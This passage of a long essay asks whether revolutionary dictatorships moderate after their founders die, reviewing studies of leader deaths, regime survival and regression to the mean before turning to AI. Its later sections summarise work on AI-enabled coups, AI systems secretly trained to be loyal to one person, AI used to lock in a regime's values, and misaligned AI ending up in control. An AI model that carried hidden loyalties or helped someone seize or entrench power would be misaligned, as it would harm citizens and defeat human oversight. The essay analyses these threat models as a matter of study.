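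They had usable growth figures for 57 of these deaths. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then checked whether the changes were larger than the country's normal ups and downs. If σ² is the normal variance of annual growth, chance alone gives the difference between two five-year averages a variance of 2σ²/5. Jones and Olken squared each change in growth, divided it by that variance and averaged the results. This average, which they call J, should be close to 1 if leaders make no difference.

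J was 1.31. Chance alone would produce a value that high about 6 per cent of the time, though a second test, based on rankings, gave less than 2 per cent. A J of 1.31 implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds an estimated 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth. The effect came from dictatorships. J was 1.62 for the 29 autocrats, which implies 2.1 points a year, and exactly 1 for the 22 democratic leaders.

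An autocrat's death therefore tends to change growth but does not reliably improve it. Growth rose by an average of only 0.4 points after autocrats died. Jones and Olken wrote in the abstract of a 2004 draft of *Do Leaders Matter?* that such deaths appeared to lead to better growth, but they dropped this claim from the abstract a year later. Neither the leader's age nor his years in office helped predict whether growth would rise or fall.

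China is one of Jones and Olken's most striking cases. Its growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. Growth in Mozambique went from minus 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who had founded a one-party communist state, to 2.4 per cent after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Iran's economy also recovered after Khomeini died, but the war with Iraq had ended the year before, while he was still in charge. *Leader Value Added*, a World Bank paper, notes that Jones and Olken show that leaders matter in general but can't say how much any particular leader contributed.

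Jones and Olken also found strong effects from the deaths of the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, and none from the deaths of the fifteen who ruled with them. Revolutionary regimes nearly always have a ruling party, so this seems to suggest that their rulers' deaths matter less. But fifteen deaths are few, and a group with no detectable effect overall can still include a leader whose death mattered, as Mao's did. The full list of deaths also includes no Soviet leader, and it treats Deng as China's leader until he died in 1997, although he had given up his last post in 1989 and his death could hardly have changed much.

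### When the assassin misses

Economic growth is at best an indirect sign of moderation. *Hit or Miss?* (2007; journal version 2009) looked at political institutions instead. Jones and Olken searched the archives of three American newspapers for attempts on the lives of national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found 298. In 251 of these the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died.

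Assassins tend to strike in times of crisis, so what happens after a killing might have happened anyway. But whether the weapon kills its target is largely a matter of luck. In 1939 bad weather stopped Hitler from flying, so he left a Munich beer hall to catch a train 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. Jones and Olken therefore compared leaders who died with those who survived. Beforehand, the two groups looked similar in age, years in office, type of regime and involvement in war.

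Autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies by the year after an assassination attempt if the leader was killed than if the attempt failed. The gap was 19 points after ten years but had shrunk considerably after twenty. Later changes of leader were also more likely to follow the law. Killing the leader of a democracy had no such effects.

Only part of the 13 points comes from getting rid of the autocrat. Jones and Olken found some evidence that failed attempts make democracy slightly less likely, perhaps because the survivor cracks down on his opponents. About three-quarters of attempts fail, so on average an attempt on an autocrat's life does little to make democracy more likely.

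Jones and Olken report in a footnote that natural and accidental deaths of autocrats also made a change of institutions more likely, but the effect was much smaller than that of assassinations and limited to the most extreme autocrats. Of their results, this one bears most directly on Stalin and Mao. They don't explain the difference. Officials may be able to see an old man's death coming and agree on a successor, while an assassination gives them no time to do so. Or the rulers who live long enough to die naturally may mostly be those whose officials were content with them.

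### Most regimes outlive their rulers

In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that the second explanation is common. They studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a summary from Frantz's university, the regime was still in place at the end of the following year in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when dictators left in any other way. A ruler who dies in office has kept enough supporters loyal to stay in power, and they have good reason to agree quickly on a successor who will protect their privileges.

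The 43 per cent is a poor comparison because it includes coups, civil wars and invasions, which are often attempts to destroy the regime. An ordinary year would be fairer. Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues found that 19 per cent of non-revolutionary autocracies lasted thirty years, so roughly 5 per cent fell in a typical year. If 13 per cent fall in the year of a dictator's death or the year after, his death probably adds some danger, but not much.

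Coups are rare too. They happened in 6 per cent of the years in which a dictator died in office, compared with 32 per cent when he left another way, according to an article that Madan reposted. The article also describes how powerful men from Hafez al-Assad's government in Syria blocked changes that his son Bashar tried to make after inheriting power in 2000. According to Good Authority, a political science website, a smooth succession is less certain where the dead ruler had concentrated power in himself or faced recent protests. It named Zimbabwe as a country at risk if Robert Mugabe died in office, but the army removed him in 2017, so the forecast was never tested.

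These figures are consistent with the idea that a leader's death leads to moderation, since a regime can survive and still change a great deal. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), who compiled a widely used list of autocratic regimes, insist on separating a change of leader from a change of regime. Researchers who treat the two as the same underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50 per cent. The distinction is sensible for studying stability, but it means that the deaths of Stalin and Mao both count as successions that their regimes survived.

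### Rulers who stay

The longer a ruler lasts, the more likely it is that only death will remove him. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, examined 123 authoritarian regimes and their 181 leaders between 1992 and 2019, leaving out monarchies. Among leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years, death in office was the most common exit:

| How they left office | All leaders in power for 20 years or more | Personalist leaders in power for 20 years or more |
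|---|---|---|
| Died in office | 31% | 40% |
| Popular revolt | 24% | 20% |

A personalist leader is one who has concentrated power in himself instead of sharing it with a party committee, a royal family or a group of officers. Half of the personalist leaders who were at least 65 died in office. Coups removed only 10 per cent of all the long-serving leaders.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite the political scientist Milan Svolik, who found that insiders are less likely to remove a leader the longer he has ruled. They give the example of the Soviet Union, where colleagues pushed out Malenkov after about two years and Khrushchev after nine, while Stalin and Brezhnev died in office after 26 and 18. Part of this pattern arises because weak rulers fall early, so only strong ones are left after twenty years. Whatever the reason, officials who fail to restrain a ruler early will probably have to wait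 for him to die. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) said that about 80 per cent of personalist regimes survive even the leader's death.

In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (2015), the political scientist Daniel Treisman reported that richer countries tend to become more democratic, but mostly after a delay of ten to twenty years. Economic growth helps the sitting dictator stay in power, and the move to democracy tends to come only after he has gone. Treisman's explanation is that reform-minded autocrats either democratise or lose power fairly soon, so the ones who last are rarely reformers. On this account, economic development builds up pressure for change that a long-lived ruler can hold back, much as Mao held back household farming after 1962.

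*The Dictator Effect* (2015), by Papaioannou and van Zanden, found that growth also tends to suffer the longer a dictator stays in office. Jones and Olken had found no link between a leader's tenure and the change in growth after his death. Both findings could hold if long rule damages a country's institutions, because the damage could outlast the ruler. But Papaioannou and van Zanden's comparison lacks the random timing that makes the study of deaths persuasive. Some other feature of a country, such as oil wealth or a weak civil service, could both keep a dictator in office and slow growth.

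The evidence on age is mixed. Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (2005), studied leaders from 1875 to 2002 and found that older ones were in general more likely to start and escalate military disputes. In personalist dictatorships, however, older rulers were less likely to do so. These rulers may grow more cautious with age, or the reckless ones may lose power before they grow old. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict after leaders' natural deaths, but wars are rare enough that they might have missed a change.

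### Ideological zeal is missing from the data

None of these studies measures how strongly a ruler or his officials believe in a doctrine, or how much they would sacrifice for it. A country's growth can improve because a new ruler gives up collective farming, or because the price of oil has risen. A transition to democracy is also not the same as a revolutionary regime becoming more moderate.

The political scientist Christopher Fariss has combined many human rights reports into a yearly measure of terror for nearly every country since the late 1940s. *Personalization of Power and Repression in Dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor, Wright and Xu, 2020) studies repression in this way and finds that it increases as a dictator gathers power into his own hands. That fits Stalin and Mao, but the finding is about rulers who are becoming stronger, so it is little evidence of what their successors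 do.

The closest thing to a measure of zeal comes from Varieties of Democracy, a research project in which experts rate, among other things, how far each government relies on an ideology to justify its rule. The ratings go back to 1900, so they could show whether ideological claims fade after a founder dies. But they measure what governments profess, which may differ from what they do. Tucker's German socialists kept their revolutionary doctrine long after they had stopped acting on it.

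### Were milder successors likely anyway?

None of this rules out a simpler explanation of what happened after Stalin and Mao, which came up in replies to *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The post argued that dictatorships are less permanent than Orwell's readers tend to assume, citing the fall of Robespierre, the end of the worst of Stalinism, Gorbachev's reforms and China after Mao.

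One commenter objected that people pick Stalin and Mao as examples because they were the most despotic rulers of modern times. The next ruler after such an extreme case will almost certainly be less extreme, even if nothing about the system encourages moderation. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is also why very tall parents tend to have children who are tall but shorter than they are. The commenter added that one could just as easily ask why Stalin and Mao were more despotic than their predecessors.

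Suppose someone could score every autocrat's brutality in standard deviations above the average, and that a very brutal ruler scores 3. If the correlation between one ruler's score and the next is 0.5, the best guess for his successor's score is 3 × 0.5, or 1.5, even though nobody in the regime has become more moderate. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that the successor is milder than his predecessor is about 96 per cent.

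| Correlation between successive rulers | Expected score of the successor | Chance that he is milder | Expected score of the ruler after him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 96% | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 84% | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 75% | 2.4 |

Nobody knows the true correlation between successive leaders. It should be higher where a ruler chooses his own heir or the same small group stays in charge, which may partly explain why North Korea has changed so little. Jones and Olken's estimate for growth, 1.5 points a year, assumes that successive leaders are unrelated in quality. With a correlation of 0.5, it would rise to about 2.1 points.

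The commenter's question about predecessors can also be turned into a test. Regression to the mean works in both directions, so with a correlation of 0.5, the ruler before a very brutal one should also score about 1.5. If the rulers after extreme cases are clearly milder than the rulers before them, regression isn't the whole explanation. The test is hard to use on revolutionary regimes because their most extreme rulers are often founders. Mao had no predecessor in his regime, and Stalin had only Lenin.

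A better comparison would include all successions, whether the old ruler was brutal or fairly mild. Regression to the mean makes the successors of harsh rulers milder and the successors of mild rulers harsher, and these effects cancel out in the average. Real cooling would lower the average. If it took half a standard deviation off each new ruler's score, for example, the successor of the very brutal ruler would score 1 instead of 1.5, and the successor of an average one would score minus 0.5 instead of 0. Researchers could take rulers who died naturally, compare repression in the five years before and after each death, and see whether it fell further in revolutionary regimes than in other autocracies that had been equally repressive.

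None of the studies described here makes that comparison. Jones and Olken's work on natural deaths comes closest in method because it includes ordinary autocrats as well as extreme ones. They found only a slight average improvement in growth, which is about what one would expect if most of the famous recoveries were regression to the mean. But they measured growth, not terror, and most of their autocrats did not lead revolutions. *Hit or Miss?* also compares similar rulers who died or survived. It shows that replacing an autocrat matters, but it can't separate a general tendency to moderate from the luck of getting a more ordinary person next.

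There may be too few cases for a firm answer. If scores before and after a succession have a correlation of 0.5 and fall by half a standard deviation on average, a study would need about thirty successions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. By a rough count, fewer than twenty rulers of Levitsky and Way's revolutionary regimes have died naturally in office, and they include Andropov and Chernenko, who each ruled for little more than a year. Detecting a smaller fall would require far more successions than have occurred.

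The objection also depends partly on what counts as the average. Revolutions tend to bring unusually radical people to power, so if later rulers resemble ordinary autocrats, the regime has moderated in the normal sense of the word. Regression to the mean describes the size of that change but does not explain it. In the Soviet Union, Stalin's own accomplices began the reforms, so the change was not just a matter of gentler men happening to come next. The statistics do weaken the case for inferring a general law from Stalin and Mao, because those two cases would look much the same whether or not such a law existed.

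The commenter also expected most big policy changes to come at the start of a reign, since rulers rarely change their minds about important things. Others pointed out that long-established rulers can become much worse, as Stalin did in the 1930s and Mao in the 1960s. But regression to the mean happens only when one ruler replaces another, so if Stalin had lived for another thirty years, the Soviet Union would not have had its 96 per cent chance of a milder ruler.

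## Since 2008: the argument that technology could end succession

Bryan Caplan, the economist who blamed the secret speech for the Soviet rulers' loss of confidence, thinks the Soviet Union fell because its last leaders were too squeamish. Caplan (2010) wrote that a Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people, beginning with dissidents, and would still be in power. One reader objected that this would not have made the country richer. Another thought that mass murder could keep rulers in power anyway, as in North Korea. A more basic problem is that the Soviet Union would have needed another leader like Stalin, because Stalin himself would have been 106 when Gorbachev took office.

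Caplan (2008) had already considered what would happen if technology removed that difficulty. *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, treats the need to replace rulers as the main weakness of totalitarian rule. It begins by arguing that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants. If so, a ruler can stop trying to remake people without losing office, and Caplan thinks Stalin's and Mao's successors stopped because they no longer wanted to remake people enough to continue.

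### The dilemma over heirs

To last, such a regime must keep producing leaders who are as committed as the founders. It could keep future leaders from seeing freer and richer countries, but then its science and weapons would fall behind. If it lets them see the outside world, they may lose faith in their own system. Caplan called this the "totalitarian dilemma" when he previewed the chapter on Econlib (2005). In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that loss of morale in the inner circle was a bigger problem in practice than poverty or military weakness.

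Caplan saw two ways out of the dilemma. The first is technology that helps with succession. A ruler who doesn't age needs no heir, and a party that could detect private doubts with brain scans or genetic tests could choose its heirs more safely. He expected better surveillance of the public to matter less, because the police were already good at frightening ordinary people and the dangerous sceptics were inside the party. The second way out is world government, because with no freer countries left, the regime could isolate its future leaders without falling behind.

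Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and then last for at least a thousand, at 5 per cent. He admitted that this involved guesswork and gave other figures for particular circumstances, which 80,000 Hours quotes:

| Circumstances | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None specified | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
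| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These estimates depend far more on the number of countries than on genetic screening. Taken together, the estimates imply that Caplan sees at most about a one-in-five chance of a single world state. He warned on Econlib (2008) that people who want world government as a defence against global catastrophes could bring about an even worse catastrophe.

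A reader of his 2005 preview objected that a despot without foreign enemies would lose his best excuse for taking extraordinary powers. The objection has some force, because outside threats sustained the siege mentality of revolutionary elites in Levitsky and Way's cases. A world government would have neither a richer neighbour to demoralise its officials nor an enemy to unite them, and it isn't obvious which absence would matter more.

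Caplan's explanation of why heirs are milder is also only partly convincing. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he argues that revolutions favour bloodthirsty believers who like risk, while stable regimes attract cautious opportunists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. Because Deng belonged to the founding generation, Caplan considers China "amazingly lucky" to have had him. But if Torigian is right that most Chinese leaders already wanted a new course in 1976, luck mattered less. Caplan also thinks hereditary dictators are the most likely to give up power peacefully, but North Korea's have not done so in two successions.

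Screening would slow the change between one ruler and the next, but it would have to be almost perfect to stop it. In the earlier example of regression to the mean, a very brutal ruler scored 3 on a scale where the average autocrat scores 0. If screening raised the correlation between successive rulers to 0.9, the expected score of his tenth successor would still be only about 1. At 0.99, the tenth successor's expected score would be 2.7 and the hundredth's would be 1.1. With reigns of twenty years, that decline would take two thousand years, so the brutality would last for many generations but would not be permanent.

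### A ruler, a party or a doctrine

Caplan wrote about how long totalitarianism lasts, but a ruler, a regime and a set of values can each outlast the others. Lenin outlasted war communism, the Chinese party outlasted both Mao and his communes, and the Taliban's doctrine outlasted two of their leaders.

Life extension would keep a ruler alive, but he could still change his mind. Screening would preserve a ruling group and, if it worked, some of the group's beliefs. Neither would guarantee that a doctrine lasted. Artificial intelligence matters to this argument partly because it might preserve a doctrine without keeping any particular person alive.

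### How machines might hold values fixed

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of values for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't assume AI far beyond human ability, and they don't claim that such institutions would be possible as soon as AGI arrived. They mostly ask whether such an institution is feasible, not whether anyone would choose to build one.

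The argument begins with how to store a regime's values. Writing preserves a doctrine's words, but somebody still has to apply them to new situations. Stalin did this for Lenin's works, but after Stalin died nobody had the authority to do it. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing a mind that could answer questions about how the values apply. It might be a whole-brain emulation (a computer copy of a particular person's mind) or a newly designed AI that gives mostly unambiguous judgements. The stored values might require, for example, reverence for a certain religion or obedience to whatever a particular group would have wanted.

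Computers can already preserve a file exactly by storing extra information that lets them detect and repair damage. Keeping copies in many places protects against accidents. Suppose ten sites each have a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in any year, and the surviving sites replace lost copies at the end of the year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that a worldwide catastrophe or intentional action could still destroy every copy, since an event such as a war could hit all the sites together.

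The next step is getting machines to act on the stored values. AI systems might pursue a goal more single-mindedly than human staff, who have desires of their own, such as survival and status. Developers could also test the systems in thousands of simulated crises and perhaps inspect their reasoning directly. But nobody yet knows how to reliably give advanced AI systems the goals their developers intend. *AGI and Lock-in* treats this alignment problem as probably solvable with enough time and effort. If people kept building more powerful systems without solving it, machines with goals nobody chose would probably end up ruling, which would defeat the dictator's plan without helping his subjects.

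Even a system that starts with the right goals has to keep learning, and learning might change what it wants. In people, values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions, so new experience can alter both. Finnveden and his co-authors propose several safeguards:

- For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original AI, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks for its judgement.
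- It can brief several fresh copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer, so that less depends on how any one of them learned the facts.
- It often resets systems that do routine work, and has other AI systems supervise and retest those that need long memories.
- It puts difficult questions to many systems with slightly different backgrounds and follows the majority.

Voting works well against random errors. If each of five systems has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong only about once in 100,000 decisions. But near-identical systems may all misread a situation in the same way. If that happens in one case out of a thousand, adding more systems like them won't bring the error rate below one in a thousand. Using systems with different backgrounds helps only if those differences lead them to make different mistakes.

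A cautious institution could also keep its AI systems away from arguments that might change their values. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical inquiry, or even technological progress. This resembles the isolation in Caplan's dilemma, and it would be too dangerous for an institution with serious rivals for the same reason. Finnveden and his co-authors also admit that careful moral reasoning might lead all institutions to similar conclusions. In that case, only institutions that refused to do some of the reasoning could keep very different values.

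They think it "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid. That is fairly modest confidence, given that millions of years of stability depend on this step, and historical evidence can't do much to increase that confidence.

Their longest forecasts also assume that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic power, perhaps because most major powers agreed to create it. It would then have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or escaping its control by settling space. It could spread its resources across the Earth, and later beyond it, to survive natural disasters. If all this worked, the main remaining dangers would be alien civilisations and eventually running out of usable resources.

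No revolutionary regime has had that kind of dominance. Of the revolutionary regimes that Levitsky and Way studied, 71 per cent lasted at least thirty years, which implies about a 1.1 per cent risk of falling each year. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 90,000. An even chance of lasting that long would require an annual risk of about 0.07 per cent, a sixteenth of the historical figure. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be below one in a million. A better secret police would hardly be enough, so the argument depends on technology removing almost every source of political change, including rival states.

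### Guessing the odds

In his review of stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare tried to estimate the risk over roughly the next century. He gave a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group then tries to use it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 per cent, or roughly 1 in 330. 80,000 Hours revised the review after readers commented on it and, in the forum version, said it could easily update its views further.

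This looks much lower than Caplan's 5 per cent, but Caplan allowed a thousand years for such a regime to appear. If Clare's risk were the same in every century, it would add up to about 3 per cent over ten centuries. The estimates also describe different events. Caplan meant a single world government, while Clare also included a totalitarian government entrenching itself in one large country and leaving the rest of the world free. Taking hold of one country is easier than taking hold of the world, and about half of the world's countries are already autocracies.

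The history of revolutionary regimes is most useful for estimating the chance that somebody would try, and Clare's figure of 25 per cent seems too low. Mao and Kim Il-sung both worked for years to control what would happen after their deaths. If the chance of an attempt were 90 per cent, Clare's total would rise to about 1 in 90. The chance of success is much harder to judge. Clare kept it low partly because he expects other countries and the regime's own citizens to resist, and they would have more reason to resist a ruler who was eager to make the regime permanent.

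William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argues more broadly in his 2025 essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* that future technology could weaken the processes that make the effects of present events fade over the centuries. He is answering the objection that these effects will fade because later people make their own choices. Institutions run by AGI could go on enforcing their founders' rules. People who didn't die would not have to leave power to children with other ideas. They might also learn to alter their own motives or design successors who share those motives.

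MacAskill's argument applies to whole societies as well as to dictators who want to live longer. If only the ruler stopped ageing, new generations would still replace his officials and subjects, but if everyone did, that turnover could almost cease too. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly suggests that immortality, completed technological progress and easily controlled AI could stabilise the world's values even without a deliberate plan, provided that no set of values gave its holders a competitive advantage. Brezhnev's Politburo is a small example of what happens when the same people stay in office, though its members eventually died.

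### How close are rulers to living longer?

On 3 September 2025 Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, were walking to a military parade in Beijing with Kim Jong-un when an open microphone picked up their conversation. Putin's interpreter said that people could keep replacing their organs, grow younger and perhaps even become immortal. Xi replied that some predict people may live to 150 this century. *Autocracy, Not Transhumanism, Is the Real Threat* (Cannon, 2025) describes how Christian critics then denounced the two men as "Transhumanists", people who want to overcome human limits through technology.

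A casual conversation between two ageing men is weak evidence of their governments' plans. Earlier rulers spent money on trying to live longer, with poor results. Chinese emperors took immortality elixirs that may have poisoned them. According to 80,000 Hours, Kim Il-sung put public funds into longevity research and received blood transfusions from young Koreans. He died at 82. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of dollars of state money on life extension, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

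Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122, is still the longest-lived person on record. In 2009 David Harrison and colleagues reported that rapamycin, a drug that helps prevent the rejection of transplanted organs, lengthened the lives of male mice by 9 per cent and female mice by 14 per cent, even though treatment began when the mice were about 60 in human terms. In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory restored some vision in old mice by switching on genes that make cells behave more like young ones. No trial has yet shown that a drug slows ageing as a whole in people.

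Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest. They concluded that very long lives will stay rare this century unless medicine can slow ageing itself. Advanced AI might speed up that research, but researchers would still have to test any treatment in people, and it would take years to find out whether those people were living longer.

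Even a drug that stopped ageing would not make an old ruler immortal. A man of 72 in a rich country has roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying within a year. If the drug kept his risk at that level, he would have a 50 per cent chance of dying before about 99. To live for centuries, he would need to become biologically much younger. Replacing his organs would not be enough either, because his brain would keep ageing. A ruler whose mind failed would probably keep his title while his aides ruled for him.

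He could also lose power while in good health. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 40 per cent of personalist rulers who had lasted at least twenty years died in office. Without those deaths, and with every other risk unchanged, such rulers would stay in power about two-thirds longer on average. A commenter on *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* suggested that a cure for ageing could let one dictator rule indefinitely, and mistakenly named Robert Mugabe among those who had ruled uncontested until death. Zimbabwe's army removed Mugabe when he was 93, almost two years before he died.

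Much smaller gains in lifespan could still change history. If Mao had lived ten years longer, to 1986, he would have outlasted or nearly outlasted several of the veterans who reversed his policies. Ye Jianying, who helped arrest the Gang of Four, died that October, and Deng was already 82. Who receives a life-extending treatment may matter as much as how well it works. If only Mao had received one, he might have outlived the people best placed to undo his work. If Ye and Deng had received it too, they could have kept waiting for him to die or given up waiting.

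Whole-brain emulation would avoid ageing altogether, but it remains hypothetical. In 2024 an international team published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, and researchers have used it to predict which cells help trigger feeding. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how each cell behaves, so even a complete diagram of a human brain would not be a working copy of a person.

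An emulated ruler would face political problems too. Whoever controlled his computers could pause him, edit him or start a second copy with an equal claim to be him. The regime would then need rules for choosing between the versions, and it could face a succession dispute even if all the claimants agreed that he was the rightful ruler.

### The date of the freeze

A method that could preserve a regime would preserve it as it was when the method was used. In 1937 the Soviet police were shooting people by quota, but in 1975 they mostly just warned critics. When Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and dissident, won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, the government would not let him travel to collect it, but he was still alive and living in Moscow.

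The Soviet state executed about 0.2 per cent of its population a year in 1937 and 1938, while more than five million children were born annually. It could have gone on killing at that rate without running out of people. Its weakened army and economy would have made it vulnerable to rivals, but an institution with no rivals would not have that reason to stop.

The effect of a freeze would depend on whether it preserved the ruler, the institution or the ruler's values, as well as on when it happened. Stalin ended the mass operations in November 1938, so keeping him alive from 1937 would not have kept the killing at the same level. A machine that enforced the police orders of 1937 might have gone on filling quotas. One that stored Stalin's values would have had to predict whom he would consider an enemy next, and might have stopped when he did.

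Stalin's personal rule, from 1929 to 1953, covered about a third of the Soviet Union's 74 years, so a freeze at a random date would have had about a one-in-three chance of falling within it. But nobody would choose the date at random. An ideologue like Mao would want to act before his successors could abandon the doctrine. Brezhnev's officials would also have welcomed permanence, because they had secure posts and feared upheaval, but they would have had little interest in restoring the 1937 quotas for arrests and executions. If the technology arrived late in a regime's life, people like them would more often be in charge.

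If revolutionary regimes tend to moderate, delaying the technology would usually mean that it preserved a milder state. China since 2012 shows why this isn't certain. A freeze in 2012, when Hu Jintao handed over power, might have preserved the custom that leaders retire, which Xi later reversed. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive for very long. But a freeze also prevents any later improvement. A Soviet Union fixed as it was in 1975 would have killed far fewer people than one fixed in 1937, but it would never have released political prisoners in large numbers, as Gorbachev's government began to do in 1987.

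## Whether AI would remove the other pressures to moderate

A ruler who stopped ageing would still need people to guard him, run his factories and teach his doctrine to the young. Most of the other six pressures to moderate work through these people. If AI did their jobs, those pressures could weaken even if the ruler still expected to die. The effect would depend on how far AI could replace people in government and whether it would obey.

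### Soldiers and officials

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig to demand reform in East Germany. Some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting for them, but the local commanders could not get clear orders from Berlin and let the crowd pass. The Berlin Wall fell a month later. A government that wants to shoot protesters needs people to do it, and those people can hesitate, ask for written orders or stay at home.

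Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for followers in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could secretly train systems to be loyal to himself and then sell them to an army. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist them. The report is mostly about seizing power, including in democracies, but a ruler who could take power without followers could presumably keep it without them too.

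If the guards and the police were machines that obeyed only the ruler, officials would find it much harder to protect themselves from purges, because they would have no armed force to turn to. Beria's colleagues needed army officers to arrest him, and the men who removed Khrushchev needed the KGB on their side.

Officials' wish for comfort would matter less because they would have less to bargain with. Brezhnev let them keep their posts and their access to special shops partly because he could not govern without them. If software did the planning and paperwork, a ruler could dismiss a greedy official without losing anything. In her 2025 profile of extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues more broadly that people whose labour has lost its value also lose their influence, and that whoever controls a large AI workforce gains it.

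But engineers would have to build, repair and update the machines, at least until the machines could do this themselves. These engineers would have much of the power that palace guards once had. Replacing ten thousand officials with fifty engineers might even make a plot easier, because fifty people can agree more easily than ten thousand. Stalin dealt with this danger by having the police watch everyone near him. A ruler could have AI watch the engineers, but the engineers would also maintain that AI.

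Officials could also use AI to protect themselves from the ruler. A committee could have the guards programmed to refuse any order to arrest a member unless most of the other members agreed. Davidson and his co-authors recommend broadly similar safeguards, such as buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers and checking it for hidden loyalties. Soviet leaders after 1953 had only an informal understanding that nobody would be shot for losing a political fight, and machines might enforce such a rule more reliably.

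The outcome would therefore depend a good deal on who was in charge when AI arrived. Brezhnev's Politburo would probably have insisted on sharing control of it. Nobody could have demanded that of Stalin in 1937 or Mao in 1966, so either would have controlled it alone.

### An economy without workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over the state without a coup. Governments have mostly had to pay some attention to their citizens because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and did most of the fighting, a government could neglect its people and still be rich and well defended. This could happen without anyone planning it, if companies and ministries kept choosing AI over people whenever it was cheaper or better.

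*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, compares this with states that live on oil. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no reason to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where rulers have spent oil money on government jobs, subsidies and free health care to buy support. A ruler who doesn't need his subjects' work may still want them quiet, and if he is rich enough, paying them is easier than fighting them.

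The evidence on whether oil wealth reduces political freedom is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over many decades, reported in 2011 that growing oil income did not make them more authoritarian.

Saudi Arabia's recent history bears more directly on moderation. After oil prices fell in 2014, the government looked for other sources of growth and wanted more women in paid work. It took away the religious police's power of arrest in 2016, and in 2018 it let cinemas open and women drive. It also jailed several of the women who had campaigned for the right to drive. A shortage of money seems to have led the government to loosen religious rules while political repression got worse, but a young new crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was taking control in the same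 years. As in China after 1976, it is hard to separate the effects of economic need from those of a change of ruler.

A bad doctrine would still reduce what a country produces, even with AI. If a government banned genetics, as the Soviet Union did under Lysenko's influence, its robots would get poor harvests too. But AI might make the country rich enough to keep the doctrine anyway. If a doctrine wasted half of everything a country could produce, a poor country that obeyed it might starve. If AI had multiplied the country's potential output by ten, its people could still be five times as rich as before, and the ruler might feel no need to change anything.

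Economic need rarely forced Mao or the Soviet leaders to moderate while they were in power, but it mattered more to their successors. An economy that didn't need workers would therefore probably keep a regime radical mainly by removing the next ruler's reason to reform.

### Other states with the same machines

States would still compete after AI arrived unless one state or alliance came to dominate the rest. A government that let doctrine distort its science would fall behind rivals that didn't, and AI might make it fall behind faster. But competition would push a government to be less cruel only if its cruelty made it weaker. If keeping people in prison did not weaken a ruler's army, competition would give him no reason to release them.

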